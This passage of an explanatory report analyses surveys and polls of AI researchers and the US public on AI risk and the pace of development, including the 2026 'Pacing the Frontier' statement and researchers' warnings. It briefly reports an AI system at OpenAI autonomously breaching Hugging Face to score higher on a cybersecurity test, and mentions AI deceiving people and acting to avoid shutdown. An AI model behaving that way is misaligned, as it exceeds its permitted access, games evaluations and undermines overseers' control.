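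Both samples also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and none of the ten effects was a catastrophe. The study therefore supports the claim that scientists and the public shared concerns such as inequality and jobs, but it does not show whether they agreed about human extinction.

### Experts who see lower risks as well

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a German-led study, fits the UCL account less well. It compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. The public sample roughly matched the population on age, gender, region and social background. The experts came mostly from the team's networks and lists of recent authors and conference speakers. The paper does not include the survey dates, but the team had already described the public results in December 2024, in *Mapping Public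 Perception of Artificial Intelligence*.

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 on how likely, personally risky and useful they were, and on whether they would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

The experts rated the scenarios as more useful than the public did (+15 against −5) and as less risky (+19 against +35). The gap was about 20 points on benefits and about 15 on risk, so the groups differed on both. The experts rated the scenarios' overall value as slightly negative (−4 on average), and the public rated it lower (−20).

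Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how perceived risk and perceived benefit related to overall value in each group. For the public, a 10-point rise in perceived risk went with a fall of about 3.6 points in overall value, while a 10-point rise in perceived benefit went with an increase of about 7. For experts, the figures were about 2 and 6. Benefits therefore counted about twice as much as risks for the public and three times as much for experts.

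According to the weights in the public's equation, the public's average value rating would rise from −20 to about −5 if people saw as much benefit as the experts and nothing else changed. If they instead saw as little risk as the experts, the rating would rise only to about −14. The larger part of the gap thus comes from benefits, which supports the UCL account. But these calculations describe how the ratings are correlated, and do not prove that persuading people of AI's benefits would change their minds.

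The finding that experts give risk less weight is also less secure, because it comes from comparing individuals, some of whom are generally more worried than others. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead, both groups gave risk nearly the same weight, and experts gave somewhat more weight to benefits.

The two groups also rated the risks of particular scenarios differently. Experts saw more risk than the public in criminals misusing AI (78 against 68) and in AI favouring certain groups of people (62 against 38). The public saw far more risk than experts in AI driving cars (36 against −11) and deciding on medical treatments (46 against 13). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so small differences mean little, but the differences over driving and medical treatment are large.

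The groups also disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes were. The public tended to think humans would lose control of AI within ten years (+18), while experts tended to think they would not (−24). Both groups thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, but experts were much more confident of this (−76, against −20 for the public). The view that both groups fear the same harms may be fair for crime and misinformation, but it does not fit these answers.

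### AI as "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody regards as beings with their own plans. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because these tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

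Their argument depends on separating three stages of technological change. In slides with the same title, Narayanan describes invention as producing new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as an AI code editor, and during diffusion people adopt the products and adapt to them. The stages happen at different speeds. A company may train a much better model in months, but a hospital still has to test it, buy it and retrain its staff. If diffusion is slow, society has time to notice problems and respond.

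Narayanan and Kapoor discuss severe risks, including accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, or making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They consider superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They do not argue against regulating AI in general. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell points out that their case does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

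The UCL survey supports part of this view. Many researchers worry about people misusing AI, much as they might worry about other technologies. But 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had a modest version in mind. Still, if half of researchers expect machines that can do most intellectual work, it is hard to say that they see AI as just another technology like electricity.

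Critics who think severe risks are underrated have also challenged the essay. In a 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and considers better governance and progress on alignment urgent. Commenters on the version posted to LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI risk, noted that it overlaps with an earlier response by the blogger Scott Alexander, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

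The disagreement depends partly on whether slow diffusion would protect people. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. If AI began to improve itself, capabilities could rise a long way while most of the economy was still adapting to older products. A terrorist group could also use a model before most people had adopted it. Resilience would partly address the terrorist threat, since stronger defences help against any attacker, but it is less clear what would make a society resilient to AI it could not control.

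O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern people, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their results support taking present harms seriously, since both groups recognise them. But the results are a poor reason to set future harms aside, because people often prepare for risks that aren't their main worry, as most homeowners do when they insure against fire.

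## The view that AI researchers also want a slower pace

The third interpretation of the difference between experts and the public is that researchers have come to share the public's wish for a slower pace. Researchers' hopes and fears about AI don't show which pace they prefer, because someone who expects both great benefits and serious harms could want it to advance faster or slower.

Researchers were divided when two survey teams asked them about the pace of AI in 2023 and 2024. The evidence that their views have changed comes almost entirely from July to November 2026. In those months, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement about pacing AI, several researchers gave stark public warnings, and a survey found a majority in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development. This evidence matches the polls of the public, but most of it comes from people who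 chose to speak up, so it is a weaker guide to what researchers in general think.

### An almost even split in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers the questions closest to those the public was asked about pace. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results from 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people contacted. They are a more select group than those in the UCL survey, which was open to anyone who had co-written an AI paper on arXiv.

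Grace and colleagues asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
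| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% of respondents preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. With a response rate of 15%, a lead of under 4 points is too small to show that the field as a whole wanted to speed up. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where three times as many respondents chose "much faster" as "much slower".

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of the public chose "too fast" in September 2026, 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The middle answer was equally popular in both surveys, but the great majority of the remaining public chose "too fast", while the remaining researchers split almost evenly.

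The difference between the two surveys' results does not reliably measure a gap in concern, because the surveys are three years apart, the researchers came from many countries, and they answered a different question. They were asked which speed would be best for humanity if everyone changed speed together. This wording removes a common objection to slowing down, that a rival company or country would pull ahead. Researchers who chose "faster" could not have been thinking of a race with China, so they presumably believed that faster progress would be good in itself. Those who chose "slower" might still have opposed a slowdown that applied only to some companies.

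### Extinction estimates from the same survey

The 2023 survey is best known for its estimates of existential risk. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one of three versions of the question.

The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general and the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control cannot be likelier than extinction from AI in general, so the higher figure suggests that the wording influenced people's answers. The means were higher, at 14% to 19%, because some researchers gave very large numbers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

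These figures are now three years old, so they are weak evidence of what researchers believe today. But even in 2023, some researchers saw a substantial risk of extinction without wanting AI to slow down. If 41% put the risk at 10% or more and only 35% preferred slower progress, at least 6% must have held this view.

This may be because researchers preferred more safety research to slower progress. In the same survey, 70% said society should give AI safety research more priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress. Someone who thinks safety research can keep up with AI progress could see it as a way to reduce the risk without delaying the benefits.

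About 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most researchers also worried about less extreme scenarios, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern and 73% saying the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

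Although AI researchers themselves gave substantial odds to catastrophe, more than half (55%) thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, wrote in its October 2025 *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts had listed none on its blog by January 2026. Even these results would predate the events of 2026, but they could show whether opinion was already changing.

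### Whether to develop AI "as quickly as possible"

In mid-2024, the UCL team asked 4,260 researchers whether they agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew, four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. The remaining three in ten or so took neither side.

The two surveys asked questions that are too different to establish a trend against speed among researchers. Supporters of speed slightly outnumbered opponents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and opponents were well ahead in the other survey less than a year later. But the later survey's wording, "as quickly as possible", describes an extreme position. A researcher could reject it while wanting AI to advance somewhat faster than it does now, and the AI Impacts survey would have counted that researcher as favouring speed.

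The closest match to the UCL wording in the 2023 survey is "much faster", which 15.6% chose. By that measure, support for speed would have nearly doubled, to 29%, the opposite of the first trend. Neither comparison is reliable, because the surveys used different wording and sampled different people, and some UCL respondents may have taken "possible" to mean "possible without cutting corners on safety".

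The 40% who disagreed therefore did not necessarily want a slowdown. Many might have been content with the pace in 2024, which was already slower than the fastest possible. But the result does show that most researchers did not endorse developing AI as fast as possible, even though they were much more hopeful about AI than the public was at the time.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more supportive of fast AI development than those who did not, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk as their main worry. Only 5% of them named it, so most of those who wanted speed had a different main worry. People who believe in AGI can also expect larger benefits from AI, such as cures for most diseases, which gives them more reason to hurry.

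In 2024, researchers who believed that AGI is possible were more likely to want AI development to speed up. More researchers will probably come to believe in AGI as AI systems improve, but that change would not by itself show that researchers in 2026 want to slow down.

Only 1.6% of the researchers UCL surveyed named the speed of development as their biggest worry. Few people think of speed as a harm in itself, and it more often makes other harms difficult to manage. A researcher who feared job losses, for example, might have wanted a slower pace to give workers time to retrain, but the UCL team would have recorded the answer as a worry about jobs.

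### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement about the speed of AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement later reached 1,386 signatures, according to its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has a way to slow them all at once.

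The signatories' only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not specify the tools, but one could be a way for countries to check that nobody is secretly training a model larger than an agreed limit.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan points out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that "ever becomes necessary". This is a much weaker demand than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for an immediate pause in training. Someone who thought AI was advancing at the right pace could have signed the 2026 statement because they wanted to be able to slow it later if needed.

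The personal comments on the website show how much the signatories' views differ. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, warns of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to build better AI grows like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would make it widely known that coordination might be needed. He would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, supports the idea but warns that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. All three count equally among the 1,386 signatories, though only Gao clearly asks for a slowdown.

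### Why signatures cannot show a majority

A petition records only the people who agree with it. The 1,386 signatures would represent 28% of eligible employees if the companies had 5,000 of them, and 7% if they had 20,000. Neither figure would show what the other employees thought. Some may have considered the statement too weak, others may have opposed any slowdown, and many may never have read it.

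Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without defying their employers. This made signing less risky, which makes a signature weaker evidence of strong feeling. The endorsements may also have encouraged some people to sign because their managers had.

Not all the signatories are strictly AI researchers. Some are company heads or people responsible for policy or strategy. Most respondents to the UCL survey, by contrast, worked at universities or research organisations. Even if every researcher at OpenAI wanted a slower pace, we would not know from this what a typical professor of computer vision thinks.

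The statement is better evidence of who is concerned than of how many people are. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, all of whom lead work on making AI more capable. Their signatures show that support for being able to slow AI has spread well beyond safety specialists, though some senior people at the same companies had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

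Recent events may have contributed to the statement's success. In the same month, an AI system at OpenAI, acting autonomously, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has evaluated AI capabilities for three years, wrote in his comment on the statement that the recent pace of progress had still shocked him.

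### Resignations and public warnings in autumn 2026

The warnings became more direct in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Coxon's resignation attracted attention partly because his job had been to make AI more capable. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the post announcing his departure, quoted in Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

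Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the post at length. If Coxon is right, public statements by people at these companies understate how worried they are, and anonymous surveys should find more concern. But he was describing people he had heard from at two companies, and they may not be typical even of the staff there.

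Evan Hubinger, who leads research on testing the alignment of Anthropic's models, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the current risk low but feared that AI systems would start to improve themselves.

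Other researchers followed. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a TIME essay on 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

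Most of these numbers are closer to earlier estimates than the headlines suggested. In the 2023 survey, more than four in ten researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than theirs because it covers only the next decade and only outcomes in which everyone dies. Nanda's would have been fairly ordinary in that survey, but Irving's would have been unusual, since only one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

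In 2026, people at frontier companies began saying such things publicly, under their own names, and blaming the race between companies. *Who Can Say No?* stresses that these are "the people doing the work" and not outside critics. Their warnings carry weight as testimony because they have seen how the companies make decisions and may know about unreleased models. But they are not necessarily representative, since Hubinger and Irving both specialise in safety, a field that attracts people who are already worried about AI.

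A resignation shows that one person feels strongly enough to give up a job, but not how many colleagues agree. Resignations can also make later surveys misleading, because if the most worried employees leave, those who remain will be less worried on average even though nobody has changed their mind.

Coxon plainly objected to the speed of development, as did the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI when they called for a slower pace on 12 September. People who estimate the risk of extinction do not always object to the speed, since they might prefer that careful companies stay ahead of careless ones.

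### The survey reported in November 2026

The most direct evidence that researchers want a slower pace is a survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The result seems to be a large change from 2023, when 35% of researchers preferred slower progress. It also brings researchers close to the public. If just over half of researchers want frontier development to slow or stop, and 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, the two groups differ by perhaps 10 to 15 points. In 2024, Pew found a 36-point difference between the shares of the two groups who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

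This headline figure alone cannot establish that most AI researchers want a slowdown, partly because it combines people who want slightly slower progress with people who want companies to stop. A majority made up mainly of the first group would have very different implications from one made up mainly of the second. The AI Impacts survey did not include "stop" as an answer, but fewer than 5% of respondents chose "much slower", so a large group in favour of stopping would be surprising.

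The word "frontier" also matters because AI Impacts asked about "global AI progress", which includes medical imaging, weather forecasting and many other uses that few people find threatening. A researcher in one of these fields could want faster progress overall and still want companies to slow work on the most powerful general models. This person would count as favouring speed in 2023 and a slowdown in 2026 without having changed their mind.

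The figure also depends on who replied. Suppose that 35% of all researchers still want slower progress, as in 2023, but that they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about the risks of AI. They would then make up about 52% of the respondents. A difference that large could plausibly arise if a survey takes place soon after prominent researchers have warned of human extinction, since people who share their fears have more reason to take part. Ruling it out would require knowing how the team chose its sample, how many people responded, and whether they resembled those who did not.

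### Did researchers change their minds?

Researchers' views may have shifted between 2023 and 2026, but much of the difference in the findings arises because survey teams and journalists heard from different people about different things. AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading conferences, the UCL team included almost anyone who had written about AI, and the July 2026 statement came from employees of a few companies. These groups gave their views on the best speed for humanity, the fastest possible development and tools for use in an emergency. None of these is the same as slowing frontier development.

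Researchers' views on catastrophe have also been stable in the past, even when they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers' combined forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median estimates of extinction risk stayed at 5% and 10% on the two questions that Grace and colleagues asked both times. The share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

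However, researchers have had stronger reasons to reconsider since then. In 2023 they expected that it would take about 19 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Less than three years later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The 2023 forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 22 years, but in July 2026 Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, wrote that AI was already "making frontier math breakthroughs".

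Researchers already took the dangers of automating AI research fairly seriously in 2023. Grace and colleagues described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was roughly an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. Researchers could therefore have become more worried in 2026 without adopting a new theory, just by coming to believe that a situation they had placed decades away might be a few years off.

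The 2023 survey question was about a change of speed that would affect everyone equally, and even on those terms only about a third of researchers preferred slower progress. People at frontier companies called for the same kind of slowdown in 2026, when they urged governments to restrain all the competitors together. If a majority of researchers now prefers slower progress, fear of losing the race cannot explain why most did not in 2023.

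Researchers could also have moved towards a slowdown without changing what they want, because the pace of AI has changed. In the AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents wanted progress to be slower than the "current speed", which meant the speed in October 2023, and 27% were happy with that speed. If AI has since accelerated, as several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* believe, all of these researchers, 62% of respondents, might now think it is moving too fast. That would be enough to produce a majority like the one reported in November, although some of them have probably grown used to the faster pace or come to like it.

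More researchers therefore probably want a slowdown now than in 2023, but it is uncertain whether most do. The evidence of a shift is strongest for senior staff at frontier companies, who publicly supported a slowdown, and weakest for the university researchers who made up most of the UCL sample. AI Impacts could test this by repeating its 2023 question with a similar sample and also asking whether researchers would prefer to return to the speed of 2023.

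## How firmly the public wants AI to slow down

In polls of the public, which use better samples than most surveys of AI researchers, majorities keep saying that AI is moving too fast. But people will answer a pollster's question about almost anything, and "too fast" is an easy answer to give about a new technology. A firm opinion should last for years and hold when people have to give something up for it. US opinion on AI's pace has met that standard fairly well, though it is less clear that people care enough to act on it.

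### The pace polls of February and September

Pew's poll of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 in September provide the main evidence on how the public sees AI's pace. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported Pew's full results in *Americans and AI 2026*, and Labow and Fortune reported AP-NORC's. The table below compares the two polls.

On 9–11 May, well before the September warnings, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives results from 2023, the year of the first call for a pause.

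| Poll of US adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The February and September results for "too fast" are almost the same, but the two polls are not comparable enough to show that the public ignored the warnings from frontier companies in early September. This is mainly because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and AP-NORC did not. In AP-NORC's poll, people without a view had to pick one of the three other answers or skip the question.

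Pew's "not sure" option could greatly affect the comparison with AP-NORC's poll. If Pew had left it out and the people who chose it had split like everyone else, 75% would have said "too quickly" in February, and AP-NORC's 64% would look like a fall of 11 points. If they had all chosen one of the other two answers, the February figure would have stayed at 63% and opinion would look unchanged. The second possibility is plausible because "about right" is a natural choice for someone with no opinion, and it was 8 points more common in AP-NORC's poll.

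Under either assumption, alarm did not rise sharply after September. There could still have been a small rise that the polls didn't detect, since their combined sampling error is about 3 points. The pollsters also used different panels, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States. To measure the effect of the warnings, one organisation would have to ask the same question before and after them.

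The 2023 and February 2026 results are a little easier to compare because both have a category for people who were unsure. From 2023 to 2026, the share saying "too fast" rose by 14 percentage points and the share content with the pace fell by 11. The surveys came from separate projects with different samples, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but only a large difference in method could account for all of it.

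YouGov (2026) also asked Americans in February about investment in AI, which has more to do with development than with chatbots at work. A majority (54%) thought companies were investing too much, 22% thought the amount was right and 4% thought it was too little. That last figure is close to the 2% who told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly.

### Who says AI is moving too fast

In Pew's February survey, most people in every group that Gottfried and colleagues compared said AI was advancing too quickly. The share was 68% among women and 58% among men, and ranged from 61% to 65% across age groups. More than half of Black adults agreed, as did around six in ten or more White, Hispanic and Asian adults. Such similar answers could reflect a widely shared judgement or a stock reply that people give easily.

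Political party makes more difference. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 69% of independents said so. The Republican results differ by 14 points between the two polls, compared with one point for Democrats.

Republicans may have moved towards the position of President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. If so, some of their concern about pace in May was weak enough for a party leader to change. But YouGov's poll had a higher "too fast" share overall, so the difference may reflect the pollsters more than a change in Republicans' views. The margin of error for Republicans alone is also wider than the 2.9 points for AP-NORC's full sample, so it is uncertain whether a majority of them thought AI was moving too fast.

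AI's pace has not become an ordinary partisan issue. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

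### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) lists six rounds, between November 2021 and June 2026, of a survey question on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The question is one of the longest-running measures of public feeling about AI. In the first round, Pew introduced it by describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech. Pew later dropped this description, and the share of people who were more concerned than excited hardly changed in the next round.

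That round took place in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early August 2023 the share had jumped to about half of adults, where it has stayed. Over the whole period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

The overall level of public concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and June 2026, even though AI systems improved enormously and about half of adults took up chatbots. If people were only reacting to the news, their concern would probably have changed more. However, Pew's question is about AI in daily life. It measures the general mood behind people's answers on pace, but cannot show whether those answers are equally stable.

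Young adults have changed their minds the most. Pew Research Center found that in 2021, people under 30 were nearly as likely to be mainly excited about AI (25%) as mainly concerned (31%). By June 2026, five times as many were mainly concerned as mainly excited. Older adults mostly became worried by 2023, while young people's concern kept rising after that.

Answers to another repeated question have been less steady. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, so at least some people changed their views. In 2026, 52% chose the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and people with mixed feelings may switch to and from that answer quite easily. Among adults under 30, though, the share seeing more harm rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in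 2026, which is too large a change to explain by such switching.

### Choosing between speed and safety

A person can say AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. Some pollsters have therefore made people choose between speed and caution.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes US technological competitiveness and so has no obvious interest in exaggerating support for a slowdown. In the survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% wanted the government to prioritise speed even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

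Two other polls found similar majorities. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favoured rapid advances (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

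The share choosing caution was close to 80% in all three polls, but the share choosing speed was at least twice as high in the two where everyone picked a side as in the third. The polls on pace show a similar pattern. Pew, which let people say they were unsure, found about the same "too fast" share as AP-NORC but lower shares for the other two answers. This may be a coincidence, since the wordings differ. But it would make sense if most people who want caution know that they do, and people without a clear view lean the other way when pressed.

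However, the choices were rather easy. Few people will say that a business should rush and make mistakes. Gallup described the downside of caution as slower AI development, which sounds painless unless someone is thinking of a particular benefit, such as a cancer drug that would arrive five years later.

Many people may also think they can have both safety and speed. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both this lead and rules that might slow AI down. Some may believe careful development is the best way to stay ahead, and others may never have compared the two goals.

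The Fox News poll is stronger evidence, because its question included the most common argument for speed and eight in ten voters still chose caution. AP-NORC found similar priorities in September 2026. According to Fortune, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China.

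### Support for a pause

A pause is a more drastic policy than keeping safety rules. The most detailed survey on a pause comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for one. The institute still campaigns on the issue. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Hardin (2026) announced the institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support.

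The institute's survey of 2,000 US adults ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions respondents read. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

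Both descriptions mentioned supporters and critics, but the one for superhuman AI added that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", which may have made some people more anxious. Respondents also rated a list of possible benefits and risks, including human extinction. If they did this before answering the policy questions, as the order of the published results suggests, the risks would have been fresh in their minds.

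The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents could support several approaches, so at least 37% backed both. They might want a pause first and slow development later, but some probably agreed with whatever the pollster suggested. People who knew least about AI's current abilities favored heavy regulation and an immediate pause over the other approaches, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development.

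Questions that made people pick one position are more informative. On superhuman AI, 64% said developers should either never build it or wait until it was safe and controllable, with 30% of all adults choosing "never". On expert-level AI, 17% said "never" and 40% said developers should wait for proof of safety.

Only 5% wanted developers to build either technology "as quickly as possible". The institute presents this as support for the status quo, which it describes as fast and unregulated. But respondents could also say that companies should develop the technology through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. In Bryson Gillette's detailed results, the two answers total 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, although in its own summary the expert-level figure is just under one in ten. Support for the status quo was low, but probably higher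 than 5%.

A poll without a campaigning sponsor found just as much support for a pause. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Of these, 67% were in favour of a temporary pause on developing AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place", 16% were against and 17% were unsure. The 36% who were strongly in favour outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one.

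The Future of Life Institute's sponsorship therefore does not seem to explain its 64% result. Verasight's wording was not perfectly neutral either, because it said that "some experts" had proposed a pause without mentioning that others opposed one. The two pauses would also end under different conditions. The first would end when Congress passed stronger regulations, which could happen within months. The second would end when developers proved that advanced AI is safe, which they might never be able to do, so a supporter of the first pause might well reject the second.

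Support was similar after the warnings of September 2026. In a poll reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, more than two thirds of voters agreed with a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until guardrails are in place. However, CBS News found the same month that the public wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Some people who endorse a pause may only mean to ask for more caution.

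### People who know more about AI

People who know more about AI are less worried about its pace by some of pollsters' measures of knowledge but not by others. If people said "too fast" mainly because AI is unfamiliar, those who know more should be less worried.

Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the top-scoring quarter, 72% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is safe, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. High scorers were also more likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% against 68%), so they were not simply more pessimistic about AI overall.

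But this test may partly measure worry. Its correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who follows warnings about AI is more likely to know or guess this than someone who uses AI every day to write emails. High scorers were also older and more likely to have a degree, which could explain some of the difference.

People who rate their own knowledge highly are more supportive of development. Of respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI or machine learning. Yet both groups supported strict forms of regulation even more. More than half of the AI workers backed heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both that and unrestricted development.

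Pew asked people how much they had heard or read about AI, which measures exposure more than understanding. Of those who had heard a lot, 20% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 39% expected a negative one. Of those who had heard a little, 13% expected a positive effect and 41% a negative one. People who had heard more were more hopeful and less uncertain, but only slightly less pessimistic.

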